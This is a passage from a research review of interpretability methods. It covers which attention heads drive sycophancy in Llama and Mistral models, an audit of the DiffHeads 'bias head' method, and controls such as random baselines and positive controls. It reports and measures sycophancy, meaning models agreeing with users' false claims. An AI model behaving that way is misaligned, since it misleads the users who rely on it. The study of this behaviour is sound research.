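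Models tuned from the same base can differ in how susceptible they are to hints. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was considerably less susceptible than the finished Tulu model built on the same weights. The evidence therefore doesn't show that tuning generally increases or decreases sycophancy.

### Sycophancy before and after further training

Pandey compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and describes them as the same base weights with updated post-training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The top 72 heads for sycophancy and the top 72 for judging false statements shared 57 heads in the older model and 51 in the newer one. Pandey takes this as evidence that the circuit persisted while the behaviour changed.

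The overlaps of 57 and 51 heads are each between two tasks within one checkpoint, so they don't show whether the two checkpoints use the same heads. The newer model could have used entirely different heads from the older one and still had 51 in common across the tasks. Answering that requires the overlap between the two models' sycophancy lists.

The same limitation appears in a second pair, Mistral-7B and its DPO-trained version, Zephyr-7B. Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral in Pandey's test, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr. The correlation barely changed in either pair, even though sycophancy fell sharply in one and rose sharply in the other, so it is insensitive to whatever training changed.

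Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement with false claims by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1 and by 27 in Llama-3.3. Llama-3.3 therefore seems to depend more on this direction to resist the user. But even after the removal, it agreed only about 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for Llama-3.1, so its extra resistance has other sources too.

Pandey also trained two smaller models on 1,000 preference pairs that rewarded correcting mistaken users and agreeing with correct ones. As a control, a sham run used the same prompts with the preferences shuffled at random. The last three columns give the area under the ROC curve for a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on false statements.

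| Model | Sycophancy before → after | Probe, untrained | Probe, trained | Probe, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% → 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% → 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The probe's performance stayed within Pandey's preset margin of 0.05. For Mistral, this is good evidence that a signal about false claims remained readable after sycophancy had nearly vanished. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, where the probe performed poorly from the start. Neither result shows that the same heads carried the signal, because the probe read the whole residual stream. The training also changed only the query and value weights of the attention layers, which limited its capacity to create anything new.

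### Larger models spread the effect over more heads

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how concentrated self-commitment is in models of very different sizes. Self-commitment is the influence of a model's own earlier answer on its next one. For example, a model might have answered "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" before the user asks "Is chess a game?" Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another, so that the two differed in a single token, and defined the effect as the difference in the second answer's log-odds between them.

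For each of 22 models, Armstrong ranked the heads by attribution patching on half of the topics. On the other half, Armstrong replaced the top ten heads' outputs in the "No" conversation with their outputs from the "Yes" conversation. The share is the fraction of the full effect that this replacement reproduces.

| Models | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Three smallest tuned models, 0.5 to 1.5B | 1.06 to 1.44 |
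| Other tuned models, 1.7 to 4B | 0.61 to 1.24 |
| Tuned models, 7 to 9B | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Tuned models, 14 to 32B | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Tuned models, 70 to 72B | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Base models, 4 to 7B | 1.06 to 1.34 |

Ten random heads carried at most 0.10 in any model.

A group of heads can have a share above 1 when the other heads have the opposite effect. Suppose the first answer raises the log-odds of a second "Yes" by 2.00 in total. If the top ten heads raise it by 2.48 and all the others lower it by 0.48, the ten have a share of 2.48/2.00 = 1.24. Removing them should then leave −0.24 times the original effect. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where the share is 1.24, the measured remainder was −0.27.

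The two measurements add up to between 0.88 and 1.08 in every model, as expected if the heads' contributions are roughly additive. If the remaining heads could fully replace the top ten, the sum would be close to 2. The low shares in large models therefore reflect what other heads contribute in normal use, not backup heads that contribute only after damage.

#### Size is only part of the explanation

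Part of the decline follows from always counting ten heads. Ten heads are 3% of the 336 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 0.2% of the 5,120 in Qwen2.5-72B. Ten heads explain less in a large model, but the proportion of heads involved may not have grown. The decline also isn't smooth, since the tuned 14B models have higher shares than most of those with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Training also affects the share. With instruction tuning, it fell from 1.06 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.24 to 0.52 in Mistral-7B and from 1.34 to 0.69 in Qwen3-4B. The two models in each pair have the same number of heads, so counting ten heads in every model can't explain these drops. Tuning doesn't always lower the share this much. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 comes from the same base model as Qwen3-4B, but its share was 1.24.

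Other studies also suggest that individual heads matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of hints was spread over more heads in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller models. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), removing one head from the first layer changed 15% of output tokens in OLMo-1B but only about 5% in the 7B version. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 common heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17.

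Causal head gating showed no sign of this trend, marking broadly similar shares of heads as useful in Llama models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, gating identifies which heads can support a task and doesn't measure how much effect the top few have.

### Carrying findings from small models to large ones

Head positions found in one model cannot be used to locate heads in a model of another size, even within the same family, so the search has to be repeated for each size. The heads that Gupta and Gupta found in Qwen2.5-1.5B are mostly in early and middle layers, but in Qwen2.5-3B six of the eight are in layers 19 to 24 of 36.

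A hypothesis about how the behaviour works can carry over between models, as can the method for testing it. A researcher who has found ten decisive heads in a 2B model should expect to need many more at 70B, and should test them as a group over a range of set sizes. If removing the top ten heads from the larger model has no effect, that is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because those ten may never have produced most of the behaviour. Pandey's overlap between the heads for sycophancy and those for judging false statements persisted up to 72 billion parameters, but two tasks can keep similar head rankings while each head's importance shrinks.

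In Armstrong's experiments, directions changed less with model size than heads did. Removing one direction, estimated separately in each model, from a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in all 22 models. The models differed much more in how they used that direction. When Armstrong added a fixed step along it, the second answer moved towards "No" rather than "Yes" for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, 14% to 49% in their tuned counterparts, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

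In that model, changing the system prompt alone reversed the result. The main experiment told the models to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a helpful assistant instead, the share of question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second the same way rose from 12% to 81%. The head scores under the two prompts had a correlation of −0.31, and the top ten heads from the survey prompt accounted for −0.70 of the effect under the assistant prompt. In the five other models tested this way, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.86, and each model's top ten survey heads still accounted for 0.52 to 0.88 of the effect. A head ranking can therefore fail to transfer to the same model under another system prompt, and repeating the search under a second prompt takes far less compute than repeating it at 70 billion parameters.

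## Confounds, random baselines and other controls

If a new system prompt can reorder a model's top heads, a head score may partly measure the prompt instead of the behaviour. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found this problem in a method for locating social bias. An experiment ruled out Alam's first explanation, that the scores tracked the length of the model's replies, even though every correlation had supported it.

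### The method under audit

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced the DiffHeads method in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked chat models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. One version of the prompt demanded a direct answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step". A language model judged each reply, labelling it unfair if it chose a group and fair if it refused to choose. Direct answers were unfair much more often, and Han and colleagues proposed that a small group of "bias heads" is active in direct answers but mostly dormant during step-by-step reasoning.

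Their score for a head is

score = average over reply tokens of max(0, head write · v)²

where v is a reference vector computed from the first few tokens of the reply. They computed the score separately on unfair and fair replies, took the heads that ranked near the top only for unfair ones, and set those heads' outputs to zero. The share of unfair direct answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

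These results show that removing the heads changed the judge's verdicts, but not that the heads carry bias. The study used the same kind of label to choose the heads and to measure the outcome, so anything the judge mistakes for fairness could affect both steps.

Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models, using 60 questions to choose heads and 80 new ones to test them. Alam replaced the judge with a fixed rule applied to the first 250 characters of each reply, which labelled the reply unfair if the model committed to a group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise. Direct answers were again unfair more often than step-by-step answers, at 80% against 22.5% in Qwen and 78% against 17% in Llama. The original paper doesn't fully specify v, so Alam tried computing it at the head's own layer and at the final layer.

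### A correlation of −0.95 that misled

A reply that chooses a group can be only a few words long, but a model usually gives reasons when it declines to choose. In Qwen, unfair replies averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105. Alam therefore built a second map of the heads from the same scores, comparing long replies with short ones and ignoring the fairness labels. Across all heads, the correlation between the two maps was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of Qwen's top ten "bias heads" were also among the ten heads that most favoured short replies. The correlation persisted when Alam weakened the role-play persona in the prompt, looked only at direct answers, or scored only 12 tokens of every reply.

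To separate length from fairness, Alam then asked the 60 questions under two more prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair replies and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. The table shows how the average score of the ten chosen heads related to length and to the unfair label under each prompt. The counts of usable replies match Qwen's, so the experiment apparently did not include Llama.

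| Prompt | Correlation with unfair label | Correlation with length | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Direct answer | 0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Verbose | 0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Step by step | 0.615 | 0.224 | 40 |

Across all 220 replies together, the correlation with length was −0.758. Within single prompts it ranged from clearly negative to positive. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and a small invented example shows how it arises:

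| Prompt | Reply lengths | Head scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10, 20, 30 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Detailed | 110, 120, 130 | 1, 2, 3 |

Under each prompt, the correlation between reply length and score is exactly 1. Across all six replies, the correlation is −0.91, because the detailed prompt lengthens the replies and lowers their scores.

Under the terse prompt, length explained 1% of the variance in the score. On its own, this is weak evidence against a length confound, because terse replies averaged 10 tokens and varied little, and a narrow range limits any correlation. It is more convincing that scores still differed strongly between fair and unfair replies when nearly all of them were short, since a preference for short replies could not produce that difference.

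The prompt explained 64% of the variance across the four conditions. Length and the fairness label together explained 52%, and adding the prompt raised this to 78%. The prompt's effect did not follow length, since scores were high for terse replies (about 10 tokens) and step-by-step replies (about 384) but low for verbose replies (about 165). The prompts differed in wording, instruction position and requested format, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

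Alam had predicted that the heads would follow length and not the label. Both predictions about the label failed, which made the mistake hard to overlook.

### Fairness or the mention of a group

Within a single prompt, the score does follow the fairness label. But in the terse replies, the label was almost the same variable as whether the reply named one of the groups:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
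|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables, φ, is

φ = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) = 0.951

The zero is true by definition, because under the rule a reply counts as unfair only if a group's name is detected in it. The 12 arose because short refusals tend to reject the premise, for instance by saying that a trait is "not determined by gender". A head that helps write the word "men" would therefore score almost the same as a head that carries a stereotype about men. Length and the label together explained 55.0% of the variance in the terse scores, compared with 53.4% for length and the mention of a group.

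To settle the question, researchers need replies in which the two variables differ, such as refusals that name both groups. More replies of the current kind would not help, because the variables would still coincide. Alam suggests keeping the prompt constant and comparing the log-probabilities of fixed answers. The overlap of 0.951 comes only from the terse condition. Verbose refusals have more room to name both groups, so they might already separate the two explanations better.

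### Removing the heads, and a positive control

Alam next set the chosen heads to zero on the 80 new questions. For comparison, Alam also zeroed the heads that ranked near the top only for *fair* replies. Each cell shows how many replies changed from unfair to fair, then how many changed from fair to unfair.

| Model and layer of v | "Bias heads" removed | Opposite heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 |
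| Qwen, head's own layer | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama, head's own layer | 3 / 11 | 0 / 13 |
| Llama, final layer | Unusable | 0 / 16 |

Removing the "bias heads" did not reduce unfairness in any usable run. Removing the opposite heads turned refusals into choices every time, and only one change went in the other direction. If both directions were equally likely, the probability that all changes would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008 for eight changes and 0.0002 for thirteen.

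The opposite heads serve as a positive control, a test in which an effect should appear if the experiment works. Without one, finding no effect could mean that the heads don't matter, that the code failed, that 80 questions were too few or that the labels were too crude. The experiment scored and removed the opposite heads in the same way, used the same questions and labels, and found a clear change, so these faults are unlikely to explain why removing the "bias heads" didn't help.

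The control shows a loss of refusals, but DiffHeads predicts a gain, so the control alone doesn't establish that the experiment could detect an improvement. Alam's random sets of heads show that it could. Two of these sets in Qwen turned eight and nine unfair replies fair, respectively, and neither turned any fair replies unfair.

The control is weaker evidence that the score identifies heads specific to refusal. Removing each of three random sets of heads from Qwen eliminated 12 to 19 refusals, more than removing the opposite heads did. When v came from the head's own layer, removing Qwen's "bias heads" also had nearly the same effect as removing the opposite heads.

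In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) audited Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, without a decisive positive control. Removing up to 50 of the model's 324 heads, starting with those whose attention best matched known gene regulation, did not significantly change how well its attention predicted the effects of switching genes off. Removing 20 random heads did slightly more harm. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the experiment might be unable to detect a real regulatory mechanism, since no known one was available to test it on.

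A positive control should also resemble the effect under study. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether head outputs could carry a computation from one prompt into another in instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found no clean transfer. In the positive control, the method recovered a known signal when the receiving prompt left the task unspecified. Quirke notes that this doesn't prove the method could detect a signal strong enough to override a task set by the prompt.

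#### Limits of the audit

Alam chose heads using 60 questions, whereas Han and colleagues used 2,516, so the smaller sample might have missed the right heads. Both models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, and Alam did not test whether this changes head scores. One annotator, an author of the paper, checked the labelling rule on 120 replies and agreed with it on 87%. The rule was less accurate on replies longer than its 250-character window, and removing the "bias heads" more than doubled reply length. After a correction for this, removing the heads looked slightly worse for fairness, but the correction rests on very few replies. A third way of computing v might also select different heads.

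### Random heads as a band

For each model, Alam drew ten random sets of heads, replacing every chosen head with another from the same layer. Qwen's normal rate of unfair replies was 76.2%. With random heads removed, it ranged from 64.1% to 100% across the nine usable sets. Llama's normal rate was 70.8%, and it ranged from 60.3% to 88.6% across eight usable sets. A researcher who drew only one set for Qwen could have concluded that removing random heads lowers unfairness by 12 points or raises it by 24.

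Han and colleagues report that removing random heads in Llama raised unfairness from 57.9% to 68.1%, and suggest that untargeted removal may amplify bias. This difference is well within the variation Alam found between random sets, so it supports neither that suggestion nor the claim that the heads Han and colleagues chose are special.

Results from random head sets vary more in some models than in others. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how audio models track speakers, drew five random sets from the same layers as its chosen heads and used each set to steer the model. Accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 65% in Ultravox but only from 13.3% to 15.8% in Qwen2-Audio. According to the paper, resampling the test questions does not capture this uncertainty, because most of it comes from which heads are drawn. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one random set gave 36% in Pythia-1B, while eight further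 sets averaged 8%. In OLMo-1B, all the sets gave almost the same result.

If B random sets give results to compare with the chosen set, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Ten sets can't give a p-value below 1/11 (about 0.09), however strong the effect. Ten are enough to show that the band is wide, but a test at the 5% level needs at least 19.

The result also depends on which properties the random heads share with the chosen ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared chosen heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with random heads from the same layers, and then with random heads that also paid a similar amount of attention to images. One chosen set beat all 20 random draws matched on both layer and attention to images, but not all 20 matched on layer alone. Removing heads with large outputs tends to do more damage, so it is sensible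 to match the random heads on output size as well as layer.

### Shuffled labels, split halves and random networks

Before removing any heads, researchers can check whether the scores themselves are reliable. Alam divided the replies into two halves, built a map of head scores from each, and measured the correlation r between the maps. Each map uses only half the data, so the reliability of the full map is higher:

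reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.905 between the halves, for example, gives a reliability of 0.950, the figure for Qwen. Llama's was 0.959. When Alam shuffled the fair and unfair labels at random and rebuilt the maps, reliability fell to about zero. The stable ranking therefore depended on the labels, and the scoring procedure would not produce one from two arbitrary groups of replies.

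Neither check can detect a confound such as length. High reliability shows that a score measures something consistently, but a map of heads that respond to length would be just as repeatable. Shuffling the fairness labels doesn't isolate fairness either, because it also breaks the labels' connection with length.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter comparison in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that scanned a dead salmon's brain with MRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Head scores carry the same risk. Testing all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B at the 5% level would flag about 51 even if none had any effect.

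Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the layers of BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information. On a different task, predicting the location of named places, probes on the last layers of Pythia-160M did significantly better than probes on random layers.

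Comparing against a model with random weights matters for contrastive pairs because two prompts with different words produce different head writes even in a random network. Running the same scoring on that model shows how much of a write norm or a probe's accuracy comes from the prompts alone. The comparison is less useful for patching experiments on sycophancy or refusal, since a random network shows neither behavior.

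### Checking that the heads are really gone

A bug in the removal code can produce what looks like a genuine null result. Alam discarded one run because another step in the analysis had silently disabled the removal, and a second because the check itself had switched it off before generation began. After that, Alam required every run to change both the next-token probabilities and the text, and confirmed repeatedly during generation that the removal was still active.

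In a similar check, Kendiukhov found that intervening on the heads associated with gene regulation changed the model's logits 23 times as much as intervening on random heads, so an inactive intervention does not explain the lack of effect on predictions.

Researchers should zero a head's output before the output matrix W_O, where each head has its own slice. After W_O, every entry mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a head-sized slice there damages the model without removing any particular head. Both versions would change the output text, so a changed output does not prove that the code removed the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two versions on 144 heads and found a correlation of only 0.057 between their measured effects. An exact test is to subtract the attention layer's new output from its old one and confirm that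 the difference equals the head write. In Gemma models, this comparison has to come before the extra normalisation.

### Broken text that looks like improvement

In the removal experiment, the only result in the direction that DiffHeads predicts came from the unusable run. With v computed at the final layer, removing Llama's "bias heads" lowered the unfairness rate by 12.7 percentage points, but 25 of the 80 replies (31%) were unclassifiable. Alam excludes any run with more than 20% unclassifiable replies.

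The published rate implies 32 unfair and 23 fair replies among the remaining 55. Three ways of handling the other 25 lead to very different conclusions:

| Treatment of unclassifiable replies | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| Count them as not unfair | 32/80 = 40.0% |
| Leave them out | 32/55 = 58.2% |
| Count them as unfair | 57/80 = 71.3% |

The normal rate was 70.8%, so the run could reflect anything from a large improvement to none. Alam's usual rule of leaving out unclassifiable replies still produced a misleading gain. The rule is safe only when few replies are missing.

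Gupta and Gupta counted answers only on questions the model could answer from memory, but an intervention can change which questions those are. In one case, this changed their estimate of an effect by a factor of four. They therefore fixed the set of questions before intervening and reported unclear answers separately.

Using a fixed set of questions keeps the comparison consistent, but it doesn't deal with garbled replies. If the aim is to reduce a behaviour, a garbled reply counts as a success because it doesn't show the behaviour. Readers can see both problems if the report states, for the same questions each time, how many replies show the behaviour, how many don't and how many can't be classified.

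Some broken replies also receive a normal label. On an earlier set of 100 questions, removing one random set of heads appeared to turn 19 unfair replies fair. Fourteen of those 19 contained faults such as "the the", compared with a quarter of the other replies. Alam screens for doubled words, repeated lines and phrases, a narrow vocabulary and copying of the prompt. The screen misses spelling errors and sometimes flags well-formed lists, so someone still needs to read a sample of replies.

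### When several explanations fit equally well

Even a set of heads that passes these tests may not be the only one that explains the behaviour, because either of two heads may be enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example with two components, A and B, that both copy an input X. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Explanations that keep only A, only B or both fit the output equally well, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B. Running the same test on more examples can't break the tie, but a different intervention can. If a researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both.

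A problem is non-identifiable when the available evidence can't single out one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Choosing the sparsest still left more than one candidate. Larger networks allowed more explanations, while training one network on several tasks reduced the number. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so the counts don't carry over, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the problem disappears with size.

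Some disagreement between explanations is sampling noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts for three standard language tasks and searched for a circuit each time, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56 (connections in both divided by connections in either). Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. More data can reduce this variation, but it can't resolve the tie between A and B.

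Alam's heads are uncertain for a different reason. It is unclear what the score measures, because the replies never separate unfairness from naming a group. Reversing the question, as in the test for a shared direction, is one way to separate such variables.

### A protocol for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

These controls take little compute on models this small. Alam's whole study used roughly 2,000 replies and took an estimated 40 hours or less on one free cloud GPU. The checks that can invalidate later work come first below.

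1. **Write down the plan.** Fix the score, the number of heads and the predicted result of each test in advance. This catches conclusions that depend on choosing the best of many analyses.
2. **Tabulate the labels.** Compare the behaviour label with prompt type, reply length and important words, and redesign the prompts if any two nearly coincide. This catches confounds that no later analysis can remove.
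3. **Test the scores.** Repeat the scoring on split halves, with shuffled labels and, for write norms and probes, on a network with random weights. These runs catch noise, rankings that don't depend on the labels, and differences that come from the prompts alone.
4. **Challenge the best rival explanation.** Build a map of head scores for it, then write prompts that separate it from the behaviour. The map catches a confound, and the new prompts catch a wrong guess about which confound it is.
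5. **Verify the removal.** Confirm that the layer's output changes by exactly the head write and that the removal stays active while the model writes. This catches bugs that look like null results.
6. **Compare with random heads.** On new prompts, remove the chosen heads and at least 19 random sets with similar layers and output sizes. This catches effects that removing almost any heads would produce.
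7. **Run a positive control.** Remove heads that should change the same measure, preferably in the predicted direction. This catches an experiment too insensitive to find anything.
8. **Count every reply.** Keep the questions fixed, report unclassifiable replies separately and read a sample of the text. This catches damage that looks like improvement.
9. **Look for other sets of heads.** Resample the prompts, repeat the search, and test the resulting sets separately and together. This catches the mistake of presenting one sufficient set as the only mechanism.
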